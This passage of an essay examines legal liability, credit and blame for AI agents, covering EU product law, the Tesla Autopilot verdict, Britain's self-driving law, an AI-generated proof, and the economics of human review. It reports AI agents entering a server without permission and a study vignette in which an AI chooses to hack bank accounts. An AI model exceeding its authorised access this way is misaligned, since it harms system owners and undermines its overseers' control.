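A nonprofit has brought a separate suit under California's computer crime law, which applies to someone who *knowingly* gets into a computer without permission. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The agents may have known what they were doing, but they are not legal persons, and OpenAI may not have known until later. The court may therefore have to decide a question that Bonta's suit avoids, which is whether OpenAI can be liable because of what the agents knew.

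### Liability for defects in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets some victims claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Software counts as a product, including an AI system that a customer uses over the internet, and the company that developed it counts as the manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

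A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. One of the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. This is a direct answer to Matthias's argument about the self-adjusting lift. (The executive who was left waiting would still get nothing, because a missed meeting is not the kind of damage the directive covers.)

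The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The manufacturer owes the victim the same amount even if a hacker or other third party contributed to the damage.

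The old argument about foreseeability still partly applies. Unless a member state has chosen otherwise, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The test is the best knowledge available anywhere, so a developer cannot escape liability just by showing that it had not thought of the problem.

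The directive's main limit is that only natural persons can claim. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work at all. If a household robot burns down a flat, the tenant may recover the cost of the furniture without proving carelessness. The supplier in the maintenance case is a company with a ruined business server, so it can't claim under the directive and must rely on national law, as must a company like Hugging Face. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but abandoned it in 2025.

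### A driver and a car company share the fault

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no human working beside them. With driver-assistance systems, a person is supposed to be in control, and a court may have to divide the fault between that person and the company.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it while his foot was on the accelerator. The car ran a stop sign at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to it, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

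Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because pressing the accelerator had overridden the car's control of its speed. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025 that McGee was 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the victims.

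The jury divided the fault between the driver, who had stopped watching the road, and Tesla, which had given him reasons to think he could. It assigned none to Autopilot. The amount a company owes can also differ greatly from its share of the fault. Tesla had the smaller share but owed about $243 million, because the award included punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate.

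Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, leaving Tesla to take its case to the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

### Deciding in advance who the driver is

Jurors in Miami had to decide years later how much attention McGee should have paid. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle such questions before a car goes on the road. A regulator may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human watching it or the road, ready to step in. The safety standard must be at least that of careful and competent human drivers. The government aims to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

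Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for offences that arise from the vehicle driving itself, such as speeding or running a red light, but must still insure the car and keep it roadworthy. If no user is on board, a licensed operator takes on a user's duties.

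Injured people claim from the insurer under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer pays if the car was driving itself when it caused the accident, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A victim therefore doesn't have to prove anything about the software.

This is the closest any of these laws comes to the separation view. The vehicle does the driving, the user is relieved of responsibility for it, and a named company must answer. The Act also provides a reason why accountability should pass to this company in particular, which Watson's and Shoemaker's distinctions could not. The company has what Hart calls a role-responsibility, and it chose to accept it. It applied for the role, showed that it could perform it, and can lose its authorisation or be fined if it doesn't.

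The Act leaves some of Danaher's retribution gap open. If a self-driving car kills a cyclist through an error that would send a human driver to prison, the user is immune, and the company normally faces regulatory penalties rather than a trial for dangerous driving. The company commits a crime if it gave the regulator false safety information or withheld what it knew. This distinction is reasonable, because someone who conceals a danger deserves punishment in a way that someone who honestly failed to foresee it does not.

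The user's immunity also ends if the car asks her to take over and she fails to do so in the time allowed. The request must be clear and give her enough time to respond. Autopilot in 2019 would not have qualified as self-driving under these rules, so McGee would have been the driver throughout. The maintenance agent would not have qualified under similar rules either. It worked without anyone watching each step, but no regulator had decided that it could do so safely, and it never asked the engineer to take over before it entered the server.

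## Whether credit and blame should be shared out by the same rule

These laws all deal with harm, so they don't settle whether the maintenance firm's engineers may take credit for the repair. Credit and blame may need different rules, because someone who leaves the work to a model may deserve all the blame if it goes badly but very little credit if it goes well. Under a single rule, whoever gets the credit when the AI agent does well would also take the blame when it does badly. That seems fair, but it may be wrong in cases like this.

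### What makes something an achievement

Philosophers usually set three conditions for an achievement. The result must be valuable, difficult to reach, and due to the achiever's competence. A lottery winner gets a valuable result but fails the other two conditions, because buying a ticket is easy and winning is luck. Someone may count the blades of grass in a park with great care and skill, but most people would hesitate to call this an achievement, because nobody has any use for the number.

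The details of what counts as an achievement are disputed. Gwen Bradford, who gave one of the fullest accounts in *Achievement* (2015), doesn't require the result to be valuable in itself, so a hard climb can be an achievement even if there is nothing at the top. She does require the achiever to understand, to some extent, how her actions bring about the result. Difficulty can't simply mean effort on the day. A first-time marathon runner may struggle more than a professional, but the professional's race is no smaller an achievement, because years of training went into it. People also can't earn extra credit by making a task harder than necessary.

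Unlike credit, blame for negligence does not depend on effort or skill. The engineer could be to blame for approving a careless plan even if approving it took neither.

### The achievement gap

*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) responds to John Danaher and Sven Nyholm's argument that automation threatens meaningful work by leaving people fewer chances to achieve anything at it. An achievement gap occurs when something good happens at work but the people involved contributed too little to deserve credit for it. Danaher also described the retribution gap.

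Danaher and Nyholm expect some people to keep working alongside machines. Some will maintain the machines, much as a road crew makes a concert possible without performing. Others will carry out plans that software made, such as warehouse workers who walk the route an algorithm gives them. People who design a product and supervise the machines that make it keep the most credit, but even they can lose it if the machines work out too much on their own. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, found its own winning moves, so its programmers' great achievement was building the system rather than playing Go well.

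*Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts that automation threatens people's achievements but argues that talk of a "gap" rests on conceptual ambiguities. The comparison with responsibility gaps is loose, because a harm that nobody is to blame for still leaves a victim with a complaint, while a good result that nobody can take credit for wrongs no one. Scripter finds a different ambiguity, between the claim that people will *appear* to achieve less and the stronger claim that they really will. Both could happen to the maintenance engineers. If one of them spent a week ruling out possible causes of the fault and the AI agent then used her notes to find the repair, the log might make her contribution look smaller than it was.

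### Little credit, full blame

*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), by Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues including Danaher and Nyholm, combines the achievement gap with the ordinary rules about blame. It argues that people can be to blame for a bad outcome they didn't intend if they were reckless or negligent, but that to deserve credit for a good outcome, they must have put in some effort, shown some talent or made some sacrifice. Generative AI reduces the need for effort and talent but doesn't excuse carelessness, so its users can be fully to blame for bad output while deserving little credit for good output.

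Suppose a man asks a chatbot for an article about a common medicine and publishes it unread. If the dose is wrong and a reader falls ill, he is to blame, because he could easily have checked. But he has done very little to earn anyone's thanks if the article is accurate and helps thousands of people, even though his conduct is the same in both cases.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend that authors disclose whether, how and why they used a language model, partly because nobody can otherwise tell how much credit they deserve. They attached the brainstorming document that ChatGPT had produced for their own article.

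The argument is sound, but it compares two different acts. The man earns no credit for writing the article, but he does earn blame for publishing it unchecked. Credit and blame seem more symmetrical if we consider only the checking. An editor who spots a subtle error in a model's draft deserves credit, and one who lets it through deserves blame. Some asymmetry remains, because people expect competent checking and rarely praise it.

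### The spanning-tree paper

In November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) solved an old problem in computer science by giving the algorithm its title describes. In a network whose links have weights, such as lengths, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point with the smallest total weight. An algorithm is linear-time if its number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network, and deterministic if it makes no random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that computer scientists already had a randomised linear-time algorithm, and a deterministic one that was "ridiculously *close*" to linear.

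Aaronson also quotes the paper's statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers then carefully verified the work before simplifying and clarifying it.

The result is clearly valuable, though more for theory than for practice, since the older algorithms were already about as fast as anyone needed. The answers on the other two conditions differ for the researchers, the model and OpenAI.

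By their own account, the researchers contributed very little to finding the ideas, which was the hardest part. They came to understand the proof only after the ideas existed, so their understanding can't explain where the ideas came from. They deserve credit for a paper that others can read and rely on, which may have been difficult to produce. This is roughly the credit their statement claims.

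The model's search explains the ideas, so the model satisfies the competence condition at least as far as causal authorship goes. It is harder to say whether it understood what it was doing, in Bradford's sense, or whether the problem was difficult for it. The problem was difficult for people, since it had been open for decades and Aaronson's wife Dana spent about two years on it, but so is multiplying nine-digit numbers, and nobody admires a calculator for doing that. The researchers ran Astra at its "Ultra" and "Max" effort settings, which is better evidence because it suggests that the problem was hard for the model too. These settings don't show that the model gave anything up or had to resist an urge to stop, so if an achievement requires sacrifice, this may not be one.

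Building Astra was difficult and took great competence, but OpenAI's achievement was the model. OpenAI has the same relation to the algorithm as AlphaGo's programmers have to a winning move. It could expect Astra to solve *some* open problem, but credit for a theorem goes to whoever found the particular ideas in it.

Blame doesn't need as close a connection to the particular outcome as credit does, since negligence depends on the general kind of risk. A developer may therefore be to blame for what its model did even if its role was too remote to deserve credit.

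Suppose the proof had contained a serious error. The three researchers would have had to answer for it, because they had said they verified the proof. They would have been to blame for publishing the model's mistake if they had checked the proof carelessly, but if they had checked it well, they would probably have owed readers only a correction.

Some other uses of Astra models leave the researchers more of the credit. According to the statement in *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026), a researcher had already proved a result for networks in which every point is linked to every other. GPT-6 Astra extended it to all networks, again by dividing the problem into two cases. For another part of the paper, the researcher heard from a colleague that an existing method also worked in a new setting, wondered whether it could solve a larger problem, and asked the model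 to try. The researcher's competence explains a good part of these results. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) acknowledges only that two models "assisted with the development of some proofs", which could describe either kind of use.

### How people judge the same conduct

Psychologists knew before chatbots that people judge good and bad outcomes differently. In a 2003 study, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme after hearing that it will also affect the environment, and says he doesn't care about that effect. When the effect was harmful, 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally, but when it was helpful, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Across this experiment and a similar one, people gave the harmful character an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful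 one 1.4 for praise.

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested the asymmetry between credit and blame in AI-assisted writing with 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who published a blog post after skimming it. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Robin had written it by hand, with a standard language model, or with a "personalised" model trained on Robin's earlier writing. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

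The table shows how the ratings changed when Robin used a standard model instead of writing the post by hand. *d* is this change divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A programming error spoiled the handwritten condition in Singapore.

| Country | Credit for a useful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18.5 points less (*d* = 0.74) | 11.4 points more (*d* = 0.67) |
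| United States | 24.7 points less (*d* = 0.96) | 5.5 points more (*d* = 0.33, not significant) |
| China | 11.8 points less (*d* = 0.59) | 3.1 points less (*d* = 0.20, not significant) |

Using AI reduced Robin's credit in Britain, the United States and Singapore, but didn't reduce the blame by a statistically significant amount in any of them. The personalised model restored most of the credit. In all three countries, Robin got 14 to 18 points more with it than with the standard model, and not significantly less than for writing by hand. Some participants explained that the post still came from Robin's own work. This fits the competence condition, since Robin's earlier skill helps to explain the new post, even though Robin did no more work on it than a user of the standard model.

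Participants in every condition also gave more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one, even when Robin used no AI. That suggests AI widens an existing asymmetry. But Earp and colleagues warn that credit and blame were measured on different scales, so 60 points of one may not equal 60 points of the other. Nobody rated how much blame Robin deserved for skimming a post that happened to be useful. The data come from the summer of 2023, when most people had little experience of these models, and opinions may have changed since.

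### Where the blame goes when a human works with AI

Robin's model was a tool. Two later sets of experiments describe AI systems that do more, and at first sight they contradict each other.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a team of either two humans or a human and an AI that made a mistake in processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't make clear which member had caused the mistake. Participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by between 7 and 14 points out of 100 (*d* from 0.24 to 0.71). This held even when they imagined themselves as the human, although people usually try to avoid blame. The effect seems to depend on how free to act participants thought the AI was, not on whether they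 thought it had a mind. The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they didn't publish their analysis plans beforehand.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants exactly who had done what. In their main experiment, with about 160 people, an AI system hacks into bank accounts to make money. When the user had told it to hack the accounts, people blamed the user much more than the AI (87 points to 47, *d* = 0.96). When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they blamed the AI more (74 to 50, *d* = 0.48). Blame hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal.

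The two results are compatible. When people don't know who made a mistake, they seem to assume the human was in charge. When they know the AI chose the harmful method by itself, they blame the AI more. But the user who had made a harmless request still got about 50 points of blame. Participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the AI heavily without excusing the user.

The second version is close to the maintenance case. Carro and Lagnado also found that when they added the developer to the story, people saw the developer as an important cause. This made the user seem less of a cause, but did not make the AI seem less of one. If jurors think the same way, a firm that wants to look less responsible would do better to blame the developer than the AI.

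Neither set of experiments measured credit. It would be useful to know whether people who give an AI 74 points of blame for choosing a crime would give it as much credit for choosing a brilliant proof.

### Credit lost through disclosure

If AI use reduces credit, people who honestly disclose it are penalised. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) describes interviews with managers, editors and reporters in Chinese newsrooms. Many used AI to draft, summarise and translate, but were reluctant to tell colleagues, who might think them lazy or careless. Ye calls the result a "dark forest of effort", in which everyone hides their own methods and sees only other people's finished work. A journalist who has checked every fact and can defend every sentence may still lose credit just for mentioning the AI.

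It is unclear how large this loss is. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* reviews 47 studies of how readers respond to news labelled as AI-written. In the 28 with a usable result on credibility, the label mostly made no difference or made one only under certain conditions, so there was no uniform "AI penalty". But these studies measured whether readers believed the news, not whether they admired the journalist, and readers could find an article credible while still thinking that its author had done little.

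Mathematicians disclose AI use fairly often, though it is still normal not to mention it. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) examined 152 papers that appeared in two fields during one week in September. AI had helped with the mathematics in 53 of them (35%) by their own account. Only six stated that their authors had used no AI, and 85 (56%) didn't address the matter. Some of those 85 must have used none, so the figure doesn't measure how many people were hiding something. De Bie recommends naming the model and the theorem it helped with. A statement that precise can protect credit as well as reduce it, because readers can see what the humans did themselves.

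### A bias or two standards

Part of the asymmetry, the difference between praise and blame, is easy to justify without appealing to bias. Knobe's chairman is indifferent to the environment in both stories. He deserves blame for the harm because not caring about it is a fault, but he deserves no praise for a benefit he didn't care about. Oddly, people also judged differently whether he acted intentionally, although his attitude was the same each time. Some philosophers think the wish to blame him distorted people's judgement, while Knobe came to think moral considerations are part of the ordinary idea of acting intentionally.

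Likewise, Robin was careless to publish a post after a quick skim, and this doesn't become an accomplishment when the post turns out to be useful. Even the extra blame from British participants may be reasonable, if they thought a chatbot's text needed more checking than Robin's own.

The judgments that Nyilasy and colleagues found are harder to defend. Their human and AI teams did identical tasks, and nothing in the story suggested that the human had made the mistake. Participants may have assumed that a person who works with an AI has a duty to supervise it, which is often true in a real bank. But it would be a bias if they blamed the human just as much after learning that she had no power to check the AI. Automatically taking credit away from people who disclose using AI is also a bias when the AI only corrected their grammar.

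Blame takes less effort and skill to deserve than praise, but not less control. Susan Wolf argued in 1980 that blame requires more control than praise does. If a woman is so kind that she couldn't bring herself to ignore a drowning child, she still deserves praise for the rescue, but people can't fairly blame someone for a wrong she was unable to avoid. On Wolf's view, the engineer would need a real opportunity to prevent the intrusion before anyone could blame her for it.

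A single rule for credit and blame would therefore get both wrong. If the firm had to accept blame only in proportion to the credit it deserved, it would owe less of an explanation as its AI agent became more capable. If it got credit in proportion to the blame it risked, it could claim discoveries that it had merely paid for. The firm's claim to credit for the repair weakens as the agent works more independently, but its blame for the intrusion depends on the precautions it failed to take. Credit and blame are also unequal for the engineer, who can lose a great deal by missing something in the agent's plan but gains little by approving a good one. This may affect how she does her job.

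## When holding humans liable gives them reason to oversee

How closely the engineer reads the AI agent's plan depends partly on what she and her firm stand to lose if she reads it carelessly. Economists have studied choices of this kind since the 1970s, usually with examples such as drivers and polluting factories. In their standard model, a person's incentive to take a precaution depends on how much harm it prevents and how much of that harm the person would have to pay for. The model has no variable for who originated the harm.

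### How much care people take

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes someone who can make an accident less likely by spending money or effort on care. Each extra bit of care helps less than the one before. The best amount for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability).

An overseer's choice fits the same model. She chooses an amount of effort e, which costs her c(e). Harm of size H then occurs with probability p(e), which falls as her effort rises. If she has to bear a share s of the harm, her total expected cost is

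c(e) + s × p(e) × H

and she keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it saves her:

c′(e) = −s × p′(e) × H

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, and the right side is how much that effort reduces her expected liability. The minus sign is needed because p′(e), the change in the probability, is negative. If s is 1, she bears all the harm and her condition is the same as society's, so she takes the right amount of care. If s is lower, she takes less care.

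She therefore has the same reason to check a plan whether the danger comes from an AI agent, a human contractor or a faulty pump, as long as checking prevents the same amount of harm and she would bear the same share of it. The agent's authorship can affect her effort in only three ways. It can lower s, if a court assigns part of the fault to the agent. It can make her effort less effective, if the agent chooses its machines after she approves the plan. And it can change what she gains by approving, if the credit for a good repair goes to the agent.

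The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, which also make people careful. With these included, a smaller share of liability would be enough to make her review the plan, but the share would still matter.

### When the model takes half the fault

Suppose the AI agent is about to make one large repair, and an intrusion during testing would do $1,000,000 of harm to the supplier. A full review, in which the engineer traces every machine the tests might reach, costs $9,000 of her time. It cuts the risk of an intrusion from 2% to 0.5%, so the expected harm falls from $20,000 to $5,000. The review is worthwhile because this $15,000 reduction exceeds its cost.

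If the firm is liable for all the harm, it gets the whole saving and will pay for the review. If a court would instead assign half the fault to the AI agent, which has no money, the firm's saving falls to $7,500. That is less than the review costs, so the firm stops paying for it. An intrusion is then four times as likely, and the supplier would recover only half its loss.

The firm has to bear at least 60% of the harm ($9,000 out of $15,000) for the review to be worth its cost. The firm would still have the code reviewed if the agent were assigned a tenth of the fault, but not if it were assigned half. If the engineer could vary how thoroughly she reviews, her effort would decline gradually as the agent's share of the fault grew.

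This is a good reason not to let juries assign fault to an AI system, and California's AB 316 probably prevents them from doing so. But when jurors can't assign fault to the system, its share doesn't always go back to the company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI, such as a loss of data and a fake kidnapping. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself, and 36% of them gave some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

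If jurors who thought the agent half to blame moved all of its share to the supplier, perhaps for leaving its server poorly secured, the firm would again save only $7,500 by reviewing. If they split that share equally between the supplier and the firm, the firm would save $11,250 and would keep reviewing. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing, so shifting even a little blame to the supplier could remove the firm's reason to review.

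Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could collect the full award from any one defendant. This would help when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim, because courts first reduce the award by the victim's share of the blame.

### Negligence and strict liability

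These calculations assume strict liability. In Shavell's basic model, strict liability and negligence both lead people to take the right amount of care, if courts set the negligence standard correctly.

Negligence gives the firm a stronger incentive to review the plan than strict liability does. A firm that reviews the plan still expects to pay $5,000 under strict liability but nothing under negligence, so negligence raises the saving from reviewing from $15,000 to $20,000. Even if the AI agent took half the fault, skipping the review would cost the firm $10,000 in expected liability, so the firm would still have reason to review.

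That result depends on how courts measure the harm. A careless firm might have to pay for any intrusion, or only for one that a proper review would have prevented. If it pays only for preventable intrusions, a firm with half the fault again saves $7,500 by reviewing, so it stops. Shavell uses the broader measure, mainly because courts often can't tell what would have happened if the defendant had taken care. With an AI agent, they might be able to tell from its log, which could show whether the harmful step was in the plan that the engineer approved. Good logs may therefore make negligence law more accurate while weakening the incentive to review.

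The main weakness of negligence is that a court can only require care it can observe. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Similarly, a log may show that the engineer opened the plan and approved it, but not that she thought about it. Suppose a $500 glance looks the same in the log as the $9,000 review but prevents nothing. The firm would choose the glance under negligence. Under strict liability, it would choose the real review, which would cost $14,000 including expected liability, compared with $20,500 for the glance.

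Courts may also mistake careful people for careless ones. Shavell explains that this risk tends to make people take too much care, because exceeding the standard is an easy way to protect themselves from liability. An engineer might add checks that find no problems but would help persuade a jury that the engineer was careful.

Shavell (1980) pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that the two rules also differ in how often people do risky things. Suppose that a minor repair is worth only $12,000 to the firm and carries the same risks. Under negligence, the firm pays $9,000 for the review, owes nothing for the remaining risk and gains $3,000. But that risk costs the supplier $5,000 on average, so society loses $2,000. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay that $5,000 too, so it would not use the agent for this repair.

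Strict liability has its own drawback, since a supplier that is sure of full compensation has less reason to secure its server. The law can partly address this by reducing or denying compensation to careless victims. Courts also usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. If courts keep that requirement, they will find it harder to apply strict liability to AI agents as more firms use them.

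### When the reviewer adds little

All this assumes the engineer can catch three out of four dangerous plans. If the AI agent is much better at the work than she is, she may catch very few. Suppose her review cuts the risk only from 2% to 1.8%. The review then prevents $2,000 of expected harm at a cost of $9,000, so it isn't worth doing even if the firm bears all the harm. The law shouldn't try to make it worth doing either, because society would lose $7,000 on every review.

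If review is the only precaution available, strict liability affects only whether the firm deploys the agent, which is useful but isn't oversight. If the expected liability is $20,000 per repair, the firm would use the agent for repairs worth more than that and do the rest another way.

Under a negligence rule, a court that understood the figures would not require the review. If a court required it anyway, the firm would probably comply, because the review costs $9,000 and the firm would otherwise expect to pay $20,000. Shavell notes that people generally meet a standard that is too high unless it is much too high. The engineer would then spend weeks reviewing plans she could hardly improve, and everyone could point to a human who had approved them.

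*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes having a person approve every decision as the strongest but slowest form of human oversight, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. The paper recommends requiring approval only for decisions above a certain value or those that affect vulnerable people, and monitoring the rest.

How much a reviewer can add also depends on how the firm organises the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a model by Susan Athey and colleagues in which workers put less effort into discovering relevant facts when an AI usually makes the decision. An organisation may therefore do better to leave the decision to a person who can find out something the AI doesn't know, even if the AI's predictions are more accurate. For example, the engineer may be a worse programmer than the agent but the only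 one who can phone the supplier and ask whether it objects.

### People who cannot pay

Liability only deters people who have something to lose. Suppose the law makes the engineer personally liable and she owns $200,000. She can't lose more than that, whatever the court awards, so the review saves her only 1.5% of $200,000, or $3,000, and she would skip it.

Shavell (1986) analyses such cases in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 who faces liability for $100,000 will behave as if the liability were only $30,000. People in this position take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. The problem is milder under negligence, where taking care removes the liability. The engineer would need $600,000 for a review to be worth its cost under strict liability, but only $450,000 under negligence. She has far less than either amount. An AI agent with no money is the extreme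 case, since no award against it can deter anyone.

Insurance is only a partial remedy. The engineer has little reason to buy full cover, because four-fifths of her premium would pay for losses that she could never have paid herself. The law could require her to buy it, but that would give her a good reason to review plans properly only if the insurer could see how well she reviewed them and charged her accordingly. Otherwise, the insurance would remove what little incentive she had.

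Making the firm vicariously liable usually works better than holding the engineer liable. The firm has more money, and it can give her time to review the plan, train her to do it, or refuse to use agents that don't list their test machines. This argument holds even if the firm is in no sense the author of the intrusion.

Some harms are too large for even big companies to pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies Shavell's argument to the developers of the most advanced AI systems. It cites strong evidence from environmental law that companies behave differently when they can't pay for the harm they might do. It also argues that insurance would have to be compulsory, because nobody wants to insure against a liability they will never really have to pay.

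The state could also tax risk. A small firm that could never pay $1,000,000 could pay $20,000 for each repair made without a review and $5,000 for each one made with a review. The $15,000 difference would be enough to make it review the plan. But the state would have to estimate the risks and check that the reviews were real. Shavell also mentions safety regulation and criminal penalties, which can deter people who have no money.

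*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability for AI agents with two alternatives. One gives companies immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. The other pays victims from a fund regardless of fault. In the care model, immunity reduces s to zero, so the audits have to provide all the incentive for care that liability would have provided. A fund would compensate the supplier quickly but give the firm no reason to review plans unless careless firms had to contribute more.

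### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The engineer may be the wrong person to rely on even if she can pay. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, address less certain cases. If it is unclear whether a risky activity is worth its costs, the party best placed to weigh its benefits against those costs should bear them. If it is unclear who can avoid the harm most cheaply, the costs should fall on whoever can most easily persuade the person who can to act.

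Suppose the developer could make the agent check who owns each machine before entering it, which would add $1,000 to the cost of a repair and cut the risk from 2% to 0.5%. This check would give the same protection as the engineer's review at a ninth of the price. With the check in place, a review that caught three-quarters of the remaining dangerous plans would prevent only $3,750 of expected harm and would no longer be worthwhile. Making the developer liable would be better, whether or not anyone regards the developer as the author of what the agent does.

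This may often be the right answer for capable agents. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and as developers come to know more about them than operators do. It concludes that developers should bear more of the liability. In *Position*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues also treat who can best prevent harm as a central question in the law on AI agents, and suggest answering it with technical research on a system's autonomy, complexity and adaptability.

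Tying liability to the control a firm actually had would reward the firm for supervising less, and Yao's comparison with contractors might have the same effect. Courts should instead ask how much control the firm could have had at a reasonable cost.

Shavell points out that Calabresi's principle is also easiest to apply when one party can prevent the accident alone. The developer can check that a server belongs to the supplier, but perhaps not that the supplier has agreed to tests on it. If both the developer and the firm need to take care, putting all the liability on one leaves the other with no reason to do so.

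### Shares that don't add up to the whole

Dividing strict liability between the firm and the developer weakens the firm's reason to oversee the AI agent. If each pays half, the engineer's review saves the firm only $7,500, just as it did when the agent took half the fault. But the developer's share gives the developer a reason to improve the agent, while the share assigned to the agent had no such effect.

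Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied the same problem with rewards. When team members divide everything they earn, each gets only part of what their own effort adds, so each is tempted to rely on the others. Holmström's solution was to have an outsider, such as the owner of a firm, run a scheme in which the members' pay need not add up to what the team earns.

For an intrusion, the firm and the developer could each pay $1,000,000, with half of the total going to the supplier and the rest to the state. Both companies would then take as much care as if they were solely responsible. A negligence rule has a similar effect without the extra payment. If the developer has taken proper care and the firm hasn't, the firm pays for all the harm. The division of liability also matters much less if the two companies can agree in a contract on who takes which precautions, because together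 they bear the whole cost.

As far as incentives go, humans can be responsible for more than 10% of an intrusion even if an AI agent contributed 90% of what led to it, though people often assume otherwise. Causal contributions explain what happened, while liability gives people reasons to prevent it, so the agent's causal share and the humans' share of liability don't have to add up to 100%. The separation view is therefore consistent with good oversight, as long as the credit or blame given to the agent isn't subtracted from what the firm owes. The care model doesn't address whether it is fair to make the firm pay.

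### Rewarding effort that nobody can see

Once the firm is liable, it still has to get the engineer to review the plan, and it can't see how hard she is thinking. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) explains a result that Holmström and Shavell published separately in 1979, which is that the best contract links pay to anything that gives information about what the employee did. For example, a manager's bonus should depend on how the firm's share price compares with those of similar firms, because the comparison removes some of the effect of luck.

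Whether an intrusion happens is poor evidence of whether the engineer reviewed the plan, because there will probably be no intrusion either way (98% of the time without a review and 99.5% with one). An intrusion suggests carelessness, but if half of all engineers skip the review, one intrusion in five will still happen to an engineer who did it properly.

Better evidence would include whether she asked for the list of machines, how well other engineers reviewed the same agent's plans, and how the agent came to enter the server. If the plan listed the server, the intrusion is strong evidence about her review, but it is very little evidence if the agent chose the server afterwards. The agent's part in the intrusion is therefore relevant to judging the engineer, though as evidence about her effort and not as a reason to give the agent some of her share.

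In 1991, Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how measuring one part of a job can make people neglect the others. An engineer whose bonus depends on the number of plans she reviews will review them quickly. If her bonus depends instead on finding unlisted machines, she may miss a plan that would leak customers' data.

Motivating reviewers by paying for correct results becomes more expensive as AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider a reviewer who can either check an AI's output or submit it unchecked. The more accurate the AI is, the less often checking changes the reviewer's pay. They prove that if pay depends only on accuracy, the payments needed to keep the reviewer checking grow without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. With a simple reward for each correct result, the payment has to grow at least in inverse proportion to the error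 rate.

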